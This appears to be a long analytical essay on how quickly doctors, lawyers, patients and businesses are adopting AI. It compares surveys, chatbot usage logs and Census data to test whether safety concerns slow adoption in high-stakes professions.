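Use rose by 10 points in the 15 months before November 2024 and by 24 points in the 14 months after it. When Alexander and Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing in the summer of 2025, most of the surge had yet to appear in the association's published figures, though it seems to have been under way.

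The comparison between years isn't exact. Doctors in 2023 couldn't answer that they were unsure, so some may have guessed when they ticked a use or "none." The list of uses grew from 15 to 17 in 2026. That year the association also counted people who hadn't finished the questionnaire, and only 1,342 of the 1,692 answered the question about use. If every doctor who skipped it used no AI, the share using AI would be 57%, though there is no reason to assume that.

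Doctors may not know whether they use AI. In 2024 the association also asked how certain they were about whether they used AI-enabled clinical tools. Thirty-two per cent were certain that they did, 26% were certain that they did not, and about four in ten were unsure to some degree. AI often arrives inside software that a hospital already has, so a doctor who reads an automatic chart summary may not know what wrote it.

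Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be what keeps doctors from using AI at work. In 2026, only 12% of doctors said they never used AI in their private lives, and 35% used it every day. Many doctors who use AI privately evidently don't use it for patient care, at least not in a way they would describe as part of their practice.

### Mundane tasks and second opinions

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about transcribed notes was part of a wider reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields, so the number of people in those fields who use AI is a poor measure of risk. They noted that only about 12% of doctors in the association's 2024 survey used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They also thought that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices would keep most doctors from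 handing over their decisions to AI.

The 2026 survey weakens the part of this reply that depends on growth. These are the most common uses for which the association has published figures in all three years:

| Use | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
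| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

The rise from 11% to 12% was smaller than the expected sampling error, so in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the use of AI for diagnosis had barely grown. The rise from 12% to 17% is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Five points in 14 months is not rapid growth, but a reply that mocked the one-point increase now needs some revision.

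The current level of use still supports the view that safety concerns slow adoption. Five doctors in six don't report using AI for diagnosis, and documentation accounts for much of what the others do with it. It is also unclear how many of the 17% who report using AI for diagnosis use chatbots. Assistive diagnosis was the AI use doctors knew best in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so many of them were probably thinking of older software, such as programs that read scans.

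Research summaries, at 39%, have overtaken every other use on the list. Whether this use is mundane depends on the doctor. A doctor who asks for a digest of new papers would tick this box, and so would one who asks what the current guidelines recommend for the patient in the next room and then prescribes it. The association's list also has no entry for checking a treatment plan, the habit that Alexander described, so a doctor who does this might tick research summaries, diagnosis or nothing.

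This matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no objection to second opinions. If a chatbot catches one dangerous interaction in 50 prescriptions and raises three false alarms, a careful doctor loses a few minutes and may save a life. Their argument is weaker for research summaries. Doctors get a second opinion after forming a view, but they often read a summary of the guidelines before forming one, when a mistake is harder to notice. It is somewhat reassuring that 97% of doctors in the Sermo poll said they vetted their chatbot's answers, but the poll covered only 107 volunteers.

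Doctors in the association's surveys have also overestimated how soon they would use AI for diagnosis. In November 2024, about half of those who answered a question about timing said they already used it or would start within a year. Fourteen months later, 17% were using it. The association may have put the timing question only to doctors who considered the use relevant, as it did in 2026. But 54% of all doctors called AI diagnosis relevant to their practice, so even in that case about 27% of all doctors would have been using it or expecting to within a year. In 2026, 45% of the doctors who thought it relevant said they were using it or would be by the end of the year, and this figure deserves a similar discount.

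### What doctors want before they use it

Alexander's argument is about tools that bypass the hospital, and doctors worry more about these than about tools their employers provide. In the 2026 American Medical Association survey, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools it provided or sponsored. Privacy was also the only area on the association's list where more doctors expected AI to do harm than good. Today's Hospitalist's *Physician use of AI doubled since 2023* reports that 41% were worried about privacy, compared with 34% who were worried about their relationship with patients.

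This is good evidence that doctors have safety concerns, but weaker evidence that those concerns stop them from using outside tools. Many must be using such tools despite their worries, since the surveys of general chatbots found plenty of users. The association didn't publish separate usage figures for worried and unworried doctors.

Asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% of respondents said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness and would keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Both conditions require someone to test a system and vouch for it, the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

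Doctors also want clear rules on who is liable when AI is wrong. The association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of using it. Clear liability rules came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of doctors put them at the top. In 2024, 47% had put more oversight of AI medical devices first, but the two rankings are not directly comparable because the 2024 list had only five actions and liability was not one of them. In a separate question that year, 82% said it was important that they not be liable for an AI model's errors.

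One answer is relevant to q, the Bass model's measure of people's tendency to copy those who have already adopted. Only 44% of doctors said it was important to them whether other physicians they knew were using a tool, which put this factor near the bottom of a list of 21. A recommendation from their own leaders was only slightly higher, at 48%. If doctors are right about themselves, Alexander's bold colleagues will not persuade many others by example. But people tend to underestimate how much they copy each other, and a doctor who wants evidence may well hear about it from a colleague.

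### Lawyers and their firms

Informal use is easier to see among lawyers, because 8am asked about individuals and firms separately when it surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. According to LawNext, 69% personally used general-purpose AI for work, but only 46% said their firm had adopted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% of respondents, or a third of AI users, used it at a firm that hadn't adopted it.

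However, 45 per cent of the respondents were solo practitioners, who are their own firms, so for them informal use and institutional deployment differ only in paperwork. Some of them presumably said that they used ChatGPT but that their firm had not adopted it, which makes sense only if they took "adopting" a tool to mean something more formal than using it.

Only 9% of respondents said their firm had a written AI policy that it enforced, while 43% said it had none and didn't plan one. More than half said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to offer any. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), which compares several surveys of law firms, describes this as high adoption with uneven follow-through. In Clio's 2025 survey, more than half of legal professionals were also either at a firm without an AI policy or unaware of one.

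Some firms allow AI but limit what staff can share with it. Clio quotes a partner at a Nebraska family law firm whose team uses ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, under strict rules against uploading confidential information or mentioning account numbers or clients' names. In a survey that asks only whether people use AI, this firm would look the same as one where staff paste in whole case files.

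Lawyers use AI for tasks that carry different risks. Among users of general tools, 58% drafted correspondence with them, 58% did general research, 47% summarised documents and 43% drafted documents, but only 14% analysed the firm's data or cases. Even a routine summary can omit a clause on which a case depends. Lawyers who use legal-specific tools most often use them for legal research (58%), where a mistake is more likely to reach a judge.

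8am's survey is better than most because it also asked how often respondents used AI. Twenty-eight per cent of all respondents used generative AI every day and another 31% several times a week, so most were regular users by late 2025. Among immigration lawyers, who prepare many similar forms, daily use reached 40%. Users also estimated how much time they saved, and the average was about two and a half hours a week, taking the lowest figure in each band of answers. People are poor judges of time saved, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that AI was affecting a modest part of the working week.

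These answers are stronger evidence than the 79% that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In a profession known for caution, the share using general chatbots rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Most of these users turn to AI several times a week, mainly without rules from above.

Lawyers' reasons for avoiding AI are less clear. In Clio's 2024 survey, the most common reason was doubt that AI would help, at 59%, ahead of distrust at 44% and unreliability at 34%, according to LawNext. In 8am's survey a year later, 46% called data security a significant barrier to firm-wide adoption, 42% cited ethical concerns, and 39% each cited lawyer-client privilege and lack of trust in the results. Only 24% cited cost. The two companies asked different people different questions, but together the answers suggest that individuals avoid AI because they doubt it is useful, while firms avoid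 it because they fear leaks. Only the firms' reason is a safety concern, and it is more about confidentiality than wrong answers.

In Clio's 2025 survey, members of Generation Z, the youngest group, had adopted AI less than their slightly older colleagues. Millennials were 5.6 times as likely as baby boomers to use it widely. Clio suggests that Generation Z workers are mostly junior staff under close supervision, with less freedom to experiment. If Clio is right, aggressive adoption depends on freedom at work as well as enthusiasm.

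The claim that bold firms force others to follow gets little support from 8am's survey, in which 39% felt no pressure to keep up with competitors' use of AI and 29% felt only minimal pressure. Six per cent said clients were asking for lower prices because of AI. Larger firms seem to feel more pressure, since only 17% of respondents at firms with 21 or more lawyers reported none. But these firms made up 5% of the sample, or about 65 people, so the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about large firms, which handle much of the work where competition between opposing sides is fiercest.

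More recent figures from Clio are higher still. In its 2026 report on mid-sized law firms, 86% reported using AI. The Law Gazette reports that 89% of legal professionals in a Clio survey of more than 500 in the United Kingdom and Ireland used AI in some capacity, and that 70% had adopted it in the past year. Only 7% of clients remembered a lawyer telling them that AI was involved in their case. Clients can't object to AI use they don't know about, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they would approve.

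This evidence doesn't include judges, because Clio and 8am recruited people who work in law firms. When Clio asked legal professionals in 2023 about AI in court, only 17% thought courts should use it, and 35% said they would lose trust in the legal system if courts did. These opinions date from the first months of ChatGPT and come from people who appear before judges, so they don't show whether or how judges use AI.

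### Who answers and who pays

People who like AI are probably more willing to answer surveys about it. If 40% of a profession uses AI and users are twice as likely to respond as non-users, about 57% of respondents will be users. A larger sample collected the same way would have the same bias.

Academic surveys can also have unrepresentative samples. *Physician Perspectives on Large Language Models in Health Care* compared doctors at two academic medical centres in 2024, one that gave its staff access to a language model and one that did not. This design usefully separates institutional deployment from informal use. But its 306 participants were recruited through heads of department and by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the questionnaire on to people they know. *Physician Perceptions of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 survey of a large hospital system in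 the north-eastern United States, also relied on snowball sampling and on whichever doctors were easiest to reach. The American Medical Association did better in 2024 by drawing its sample from its own file of the country's physicians, though doctors could still ignore the invitation.

Two surveys of doctors show how much the sample can affect the results. Doximity, an online platform for medical professionals, surveyed 3,151 American physicians across 15 specialties in two rounds, the second between November 2025 and January 2026. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, 74% of physicians in Doximity's report used AI daily and 40% used it several times a day. In the American Medical Association's survey, from almost the same weeks, only 72% had incorporated AI into their practice at all. Since daily users can't outnumber all users, either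 Doximity's figure covers only doctors who already used AI, or its members are unusually keen on technology, or its question included private use. Any of these would make the figure a poor estimate for all doctors.

Doximity, Clio and 8am all sell to the people they survey, and reports of soaring adoption help them advertise software to those who lag behind. Thomson Reuters, which also sells legal research tools, published a 2026 report on AI in law, accounting, corporate departments and government. *AI in the legal profession* (Black, 2026) summarises that report for the legal press. Nicole Black also wrote 8am's report, so she was covering something of a competitor. These commercial interests don't mean the companies made anything up, and Clio published the breakdown that makes its own headline less impressive. But a sponsor chooses the question, and asking about use "in some capacity"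 includes even minimal use.

Surveys can also undercount users. Someone who uses ChatGPT against company policy has a reason to deny it, even on an anonymous form. A doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone may not think of it as something she has "incorporated into her practice", and she would then count as a non-user in the American Medical Association's figures. These are the people Alexander has in mind, and a longer questionnaire might not find them either.

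## Records of actual use

Companies that run chatbots can study use directly from the conversations they hold, without surveying people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft now publish such studies, and they have software read the conversations to protect users' privacy. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from January 2026. No researcher saw the original text. A program removed names and other identifying details, a language model briefly summarized each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations by what the person wanted.

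Records of actual use include people who would hide their use in a survey, such as a doctor who regularly uses ChatGPT. But software has to infer from the text who she is and what she is doing, and it can be wrong about both.

### Health questions

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asks about it each week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. By June, the weekly number was over 230 million, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). If the January figures are right, the average person who asked in a given week did so on about 1.4 days, which is light use, as expected from people who are only sometimes ill.

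These claims come from the company that sells the product, and one of the smaller ones conflicts with the company's own data. OpenAI says ChatGPT received more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. But its table of these messages by state, labeled as one month's worth, adds up to only about 555,000. That is roughly a quarter of what the weekly figure implies, though the table may really show weekly averages.

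OpenAI also stresses that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If weekends count as closed, clinics are shut for 73% of the week, so conversations spread evenly across the week would give nearly the same result. People sleep for some of those closed hours, so there is some tilt towards evenings. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found better evidence of this tilt, with questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing rising in the evening and at night.

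In over 40% of the Copilot conversations, users asked for general information, such as how a drug works. Nearly one in five conversations concerned a personal symptom, test result or condition, and one in seven of those were about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. The two groups are hard to separate, because someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may be about to take it. The classifier counted unclear cases as general. Logs of every kind have this problem, because the wording of a question often doesn't show what depends on the answer.

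The measured share of health use also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations contained explicit personal health information, about four times OpenAI's figure for the share of messages about health. A long conversation about a meal plan would count if the user mentioned her diabetes once. Only 16% of the conversations with health information involved current symptoms, or about 3% of the whole collection.

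Many of the answers may be poor. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) covers 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South and rates about one in five as high-risk, scoring the responses in isolation. Newer ChatGPT models did no better than older ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that the share of health responses with at least one suspected factual problem fell 71% within two months. But OpenAI's own monitors flagged the problems, and the size of the improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. Both findings could be right, since an answer can be factually correct and still fail to tell someone to go to hospital when they should.

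### Patients who don't wait for their doctors

Patients did not need a doctor's approval for any of this. The constraints on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as malpractice liability and device regulation, apply to professionals, institutions and manufacturers, so a patient at home can ignore them. The most aggressive adopters in medicine are probably patients, who far outnumber doctors.

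Some people consult a chatbot as a step towards seeing a doctor. Among Copilot users who asked about getting care, 43% wanted to find a nearby clinic or specialist, and another 6% wanted help with booking. In one of OpenAI's own stories, a woman in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and the mother checked her blood pressure and went to hospital. OpenAI chose the story, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show how a chatbot can increase the demand for ordinary medicine.

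Company logs cover only the conversation, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not tell whether users later saw a doctor or whether the answers improved their decisions. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in healthcare, linked conversations to 956 clinic visits by patients with access to a chatbot. The researchers classified each reply by whether it recommended a treatment or test and whether it urged caution, so they can compare the advice with the care given at that visit. More than four-fifths of the conversations were a single question and answer, which took very little time but may have affected the appointment a lot.

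### Disputes without a lawyer

People with legal problems can do the same, but they are harder to count because a classifier may label a letter to a landlord as a writing task. The closest category in OpenAI's health figures is health insurance, with 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week, including questions about claims and bills. OpenAI gives the example of Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a therapy his clinician had recommended. He used ChatGPT to find studies and write a literature review with citations, and he won his appeal in arbitration.

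Tax-related conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, according to the company's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Some of those users must have been accountants, but many were probably filling in their own returns.

Someone who represents herself in court can use a chatbot in the same way. Once she files what it drafted, the other side's lawyer has to answer it and the judge has to read it, so AI affects the case even if neither has ever used it. This route into the courts doesn't depend on law firms. Chat logs can't show how many people do this, because they don't record what users did with the drafts.

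### Which users are professionals

Usage logs show what people do with AI more reliably than who they are. Anthropic classifies each conversation by task and assigns it to the occupation that usually performs that task. A shop worker appealing her mother's insurance bill could therefore be counted as a medical billing clerk.

Even the split between work and private use varies by sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and reports a work share of 18.5% in India, well below the 27% OpenAI's economists had earlier reported worldwide. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports 61.1% for Australia and cites a newer worldwide figure of 37.3% from OpenAI.

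| Conversations | Share for work |
|---|---|
| India, *How People Use ChatGPT* | 18.5% |
| World, OpenAI's earlier figure | 27% |
| World, OpenAI's newer figure | 37.3% |
| Australia, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | 61.1% |

Australians may use chatbots for work more than Indians do, but not three times as much. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who received free access to the chatbot in exchange for sharing what they typed, and who are unlikely to be typical users. The Indian figure also leaves out coursework, which the study counts separately.

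The evidence on medical professionals is indirect. On desktop computers, Copilot conversations about medical paperwork peaked during working hours. Microsoft had excluded business accounts from the sample, so any clinic staff in it were using personal accounts. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that this series covers only the kinds of account that individuals usually manage themselves. Both findings look like informal use, but patients also do medical paperwork, and a task can grow very fast from a very low starting level.

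Medical questions to Claude become more common at weekends, when business letters and slide decks decline, which suggests that many of the questions come from people who aren't at work. OpenAI has the world's largest collection of chatbot conversations, but for doctors and nurses its January report relied on the same weak evidence as everybody else, surveys, including the American Medical Association's inflated 66%.

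### Delegating and checking

Anthropic classes a conversation as augmentation when the user and Claude work on something together, and as automation when the user hands over the task. In November 2025, it classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as augmentation and 45% as automation. Augmentation made up 53% of a one-week sample from February 2026 in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

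Anthropic uses "automation" and "augmentation" differently from Rabanser and colleagues, who distinguish them by whether a person checks the result. If a lawyer gives Claude a whole contract to summarise and then reads every clause herself, Anthropic would probably count this as automation, while Rabanser and colleagues would call it augmentation. The log ends before she starts reading, so it looks the same as the log of a lawyer who forwards the summary to a client without checking it.

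How much people delegate also depends on the product. In its June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, than in ordinary conversations and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. For example, the typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in a conversation but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only users of its Sonnet models, so better models don't fully explain it.

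This makes the back-and-forth in ordinary chatbots weaker evidence of caution than it seems. Some people may discuss a task 13 times because they don't trust the machine, but others do so because a chat window encourages discussion. If so, lawyers could start delegating more when given a different interface. However, the evidence is mostly about programming and writing, where mistakes are less likely than legal ones to put someone in prison.

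The same report gives some support to Alexander's warning against measuring AI by the minute. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens, the units in which models process text, as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Yet a wrong answer to a short question about whether two drugs are safe together can kill.

### The "thinking" models a year later

Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day before GPT-5.

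Anthropic's June 2026 report has the nearest later figure. Users had turned on extended thinking, Claude's equivalent, in 34% of work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations and 31% of those from the worst-paid third. These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier 1%, which is a share of all ChatGPT's users on a day, most of whom pay nothing. The Claude figures are shares of work conversations, and Claude's users include an unusual number of programmers. Still, they show that people who use a chatbot for work will choose the slower model fairly often.

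OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a quick model that free users received in May 2026, performs about as well as its best thinking models on its hardest health tests. If this is right, millions of people began to get answers of roughly that quality without having to choose a thinking model. Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan that deployment is not diffusion holds up well for new uses, which each person has to discover and try. It is less convincing for better answers to questions people already ask, because an upgrade reaches everyone at once, along with any new faults.

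### Chatbots built for clinicians

OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers medical questions using articles licensed from leading journals, falls between ChatGPT on a doctor's phone and software that her hospital has bought. A product review, also titled *OpenEvidence*, explains that verified health professionals in Canada can use it for free because advertisers pay. As with ChatGPT, a doctor can start using it without a contract, but its makers designed it for her profession. Some employers allow it with limits. MaineHealth, an American health system, tells its doctors not to enter protected patient information.

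Anupam Jena, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, is studying 90 million queries that doctors have sent to this AI chatbot since 2024. He says that in about 60% of them the doctor is making a clinical decision, and typically describes a patient and asks what to do. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) summarises an NBC News report of these findings, which have not yet been published with their methods.

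If the figure holds up through publication, it will be better evidence for Alexander's view than any of the surveys. It would mean about 54 million requests for help with decisions about patients, made through a tool that hospitals didn't have to buy. Such use would also go beyond the second opinions he described, because a doctor who asks what to do may not have a plan yet, though she may have one and not type it.

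The figure describes queries, not doctors, so a few enthusiasts could account for most of it. Even if the 90 million were every query since the start of 2024, that would be less than one a week for each of roughly a million American doctors, though recent use is surely higher than the average. Heavy use also doesn't show that the tool is dependable. Boing Boing mentions an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of harder medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam.

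OpenEvidence (2026), which has an interest in publicising its popularity, says in a press release that doctors in an independent study called NOHARM, when free to consult any AI tool, chose it more often than all other outside chatbots combined. Doctors may behave differently on a ward than in a study. The year before, most clinicians in Elsevier's worldwide survey who used AI were using general products.

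OpenAI has entered the same market. In April 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Optometry Times (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that millions of clinicians worldwide use ChatGPT every week, more than twice as many as a year earlier. There is no independent count to compare this with. A separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, lets organisations bring their clinicians' use under central control, as TechTarget explains. OpenAI promotes it by saying that many clinicians have to rely on their own tools because their organisations adopt AI too slowly, often because of regulation. The company profits if hospitals believe this, but it fairly describes both sides' arguments, that regulation delays hospitals and that doctors use AI anyway.

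### Traces that don't come from the sellers

Independent researchers seldom see people's conversations with chatbots. According to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), research on doctors' chatbots depends on how much access the companies allow. Researchers without access have to work without these records.

One way to measure use is to count website visits. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* tracks American Google searches and website traffic for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, a long-established medical reference, from January 2021 to June 2025. The traffic figures are estimates based on the browsing of more than 200 million people. The researchers used joinpoint regression, which fits a series of straight lines to a trend and finds the months where its slope changes. This can show when interest began to grow faster without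 relying on the company's own numbers. But investors, students and journalists also search for OpenEvidence, and visit counts don't show what people asked.

A hospital's network log would show how often its computers connected to ChatGPT, but encryption would normally hide the questions, and a doctor using her phone's mobile connection wouldn't appear at all. Some hospitals offer their own chatbot instead. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that launched one called InternalGPT in November 2023, so that staff could use patient information in a secure system, and notes that there is little data on how hospital employees use such tools. Even a complete log of an approved chatbot would miss the informal use that matters most to Alexander.

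Where there are no logs, people tend to rely on surveys. *Carbon Reporting Practices in the NHS* acknowledges that nobody knows how much staff in Britain's National Health Service use chatbots that it hasn't bought. To estimate the emissions, it takes a survey finding that 20% of general practices use generative AI and assumes one prompt in 20% of the country's 403 million yearly appointments, or about 80 million prompts. The survey seems to be the one in which 20% of GPs said they had ever used a chatbot at work. If so, the estimate counts a doctor who tried ChatGPT once as using it with every patient.

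The remaining trace is the text that AI leaves behind in clinical notes, messages to patients, court filings and judgments. Language models favour certain words, so a researcher can estimate how much of a collection they wrote. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1% of sentences in clinic letters from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in 5% of sentences when a model writes similar letters. If h is the human rate, a is the AI rate and m is the rate in this year's letters, the share that AI wrote is

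(m − h)/(a − h)

With m at 1.8%, the share is 0.8/4, or 20%. In practice, a researcher would combine many words, since any one may mislead.

The estimate depends heavily on the human rate of use staying the same. If doctors have picked up the phrase from reading AI text and use it in 1.4% of their own sentences, the share falls to 11%. Estimates for a whole collection are still more reliable than judgments about single documents. If a detector that catches 80% of AI-written filings and wrongly flags 2% of human ones flags 300 filings out of 10,000, about 200 of those are false alarms, and only about 130 of the 10,000 came from AI.

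Neither method can separate informal use from approved use. Many hospitals have bought software that drafts notes from recorded appointments, so a rise in AI-written notes may reflect those purchases. Alexander's doctor asks AI about a treatment plan but writes the notes herself, so the text doesn't show that she used it.

AI text in court filings usually comes to light by accident. The AI Futures Project called ChatGPT use one of the legal profession's worst-kept secrets, which becomes public only when lawyers cite cases that don't exist. Counts of those episodes mostly measure carelessness, because judges see no sign of AI use when a lawyer uses a chatbot every day but looks up each case before filing.

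## Adoption across the whole economy

Surveys of doctors or lawyers alone can't show whether safety concerns are slowing AI adoption, because they leave out the rest of the economy. Suppose a quarter of hospitals use AI. If three-quarters of shops and factories use it, something is holding hospitals back, and fear of harming patients is an obvious possible cause. If only a quarter of shops and factories use it, hospitals are adopting AI at the same rate as other businesses, and safety concerns aren't needed to explain their pace.

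### High-stakes industries and the rest

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses, from a pool of 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About one in ten replies. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, had used it by early May 2026. The figure was 33.9% in finance and insurance, around 14% in retail and just under 20% for all firms.

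In *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare organisations, uses the same data to track health care and social assistance. AI use in that sector rose from 20.2% in the May survey to 27.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, compared with 24.6% for all firms.

American health care isn't behind the economy as a whole, and finance, where a mistake can cost a customer her savings, is well ahead. Law is harder to place because the Census Bureau counts lawyers with consultants, engineers and advertising agencies under professional services. About a third of firms in that group used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

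AI adoption across industries is more closely related to how much desk work they involve than to how dangerous errors would be. Nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, even though errors can be fatal in both.

These figures still give some support to the view that safety concerns slow adoption. Health care has an enormous amount of paperwork, yet in May it trailed finance by nearly 14 points. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked a narrower question, about AI used "in producing goods or services", and TechTarget gives health care 8.3% on that question in 2025, behind finance (11.6%), education (15.1%) and professional services (19.2%). Health care would be expected to lag like this if safety concerns kept AI out of care itself. But the official sector also includes child care, and Allen points out that it leaves out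 some of medicine's keenest AI users, because drug companies count as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services.

A bigger problem is that a firm can only answer yes, no or don't know. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that asked roughly 117,000 firms what they used AI for. The most common answers among users were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and 57% used it in three functions or fewer. A bank that drafts its adverts with ChatGPT therefore counts as an adopter even if it uses no AI in loan decisions. Hospitals can qualify in a similar way, since MIT Sloan attributes health care's AI use to jobs such as scheduling operating rooms and processing bills. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about consequential tasks, and adoption in those could lag in every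 industry without changing the ranking. The Census figures are evidence against high-stakes industries being slower to adopt AI, but they hardly test whether adoption is slower for high-stakes tasks.

Firms that avoid AI mostly give ordinary reasons. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that businesses with no plans to use AI most often called it "not applicable", and next most often cited a lack of knowledge about what it can do. North Carolina is close to the national average. But most businesses are small and do nothing dangerous, so their answers are weak evidence about hospitals.

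### Why the totals disagree

Allen compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three can be true. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, under 1% of firms would be adopters, but most workers would work for one.

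Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six rounds of the Census survey up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. The rate falls to 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees, then rises slightly to 23.3% for the smallest firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting each firm by its workforce raises the national rate from 18% to 32%.

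Informal use shows up in the Census data too. Nationally, 17.9% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 22.6% said their employees used it for work tasks. Part of this gap arises because the first question covers two weeks and the second covers six months. Conversely, some firms have adopted AI that their workers don't use for their own tasks.

The nearest comparison for Europe is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, far above the Census figure, probably in large part because of whom it surveyed and how it counted firms. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. These headline results don't separate hospitals from banks, so they can't show whether higher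 stakes slow adoption in Europe.

### From 40% of adults to a few per cent of hours

Much of the argument about how fast AI is spreading goes back to one survey finding, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe the survey as the first nationally representative one of generative AI use in the United States, and they have repeated it every quarter since. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most people used AI so rarely that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

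The step from users to hours is one multiplication:

share of all work hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their own hours spent using it

By the researchers' revised figures, about a third of workers used generative AI for their jobs that August. For AI to reach 0.5% of all work hours, the average user would have to spend 1.5% of their working time with it, or 36 minutes of a 40-hour week. To reach 3.5%, they would need a little over four hours. The essay also gives a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which amounts to assuming that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it.

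The later waves look like this:

| Survey wave | Used generative AI at all | Used it for work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (revised) | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| August 2025 | 54.6% | 37.4% |
| May 2026 | 62% | 45% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

The first two rows come from SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the third from Finance.ua's *ИИ уже используют в 80% профессий, но есть важная проблема*, a news report in Russian, and the last from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The drop between May and August may reflect noise or summer holidays. But Allen gives 40.7% for work use in November 2025, so in this survey the share of workers who use AI barely changed in nine months. By contrast, Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup found growth, with 52% of workers using AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from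 the first quarter, and 15% using it daily.

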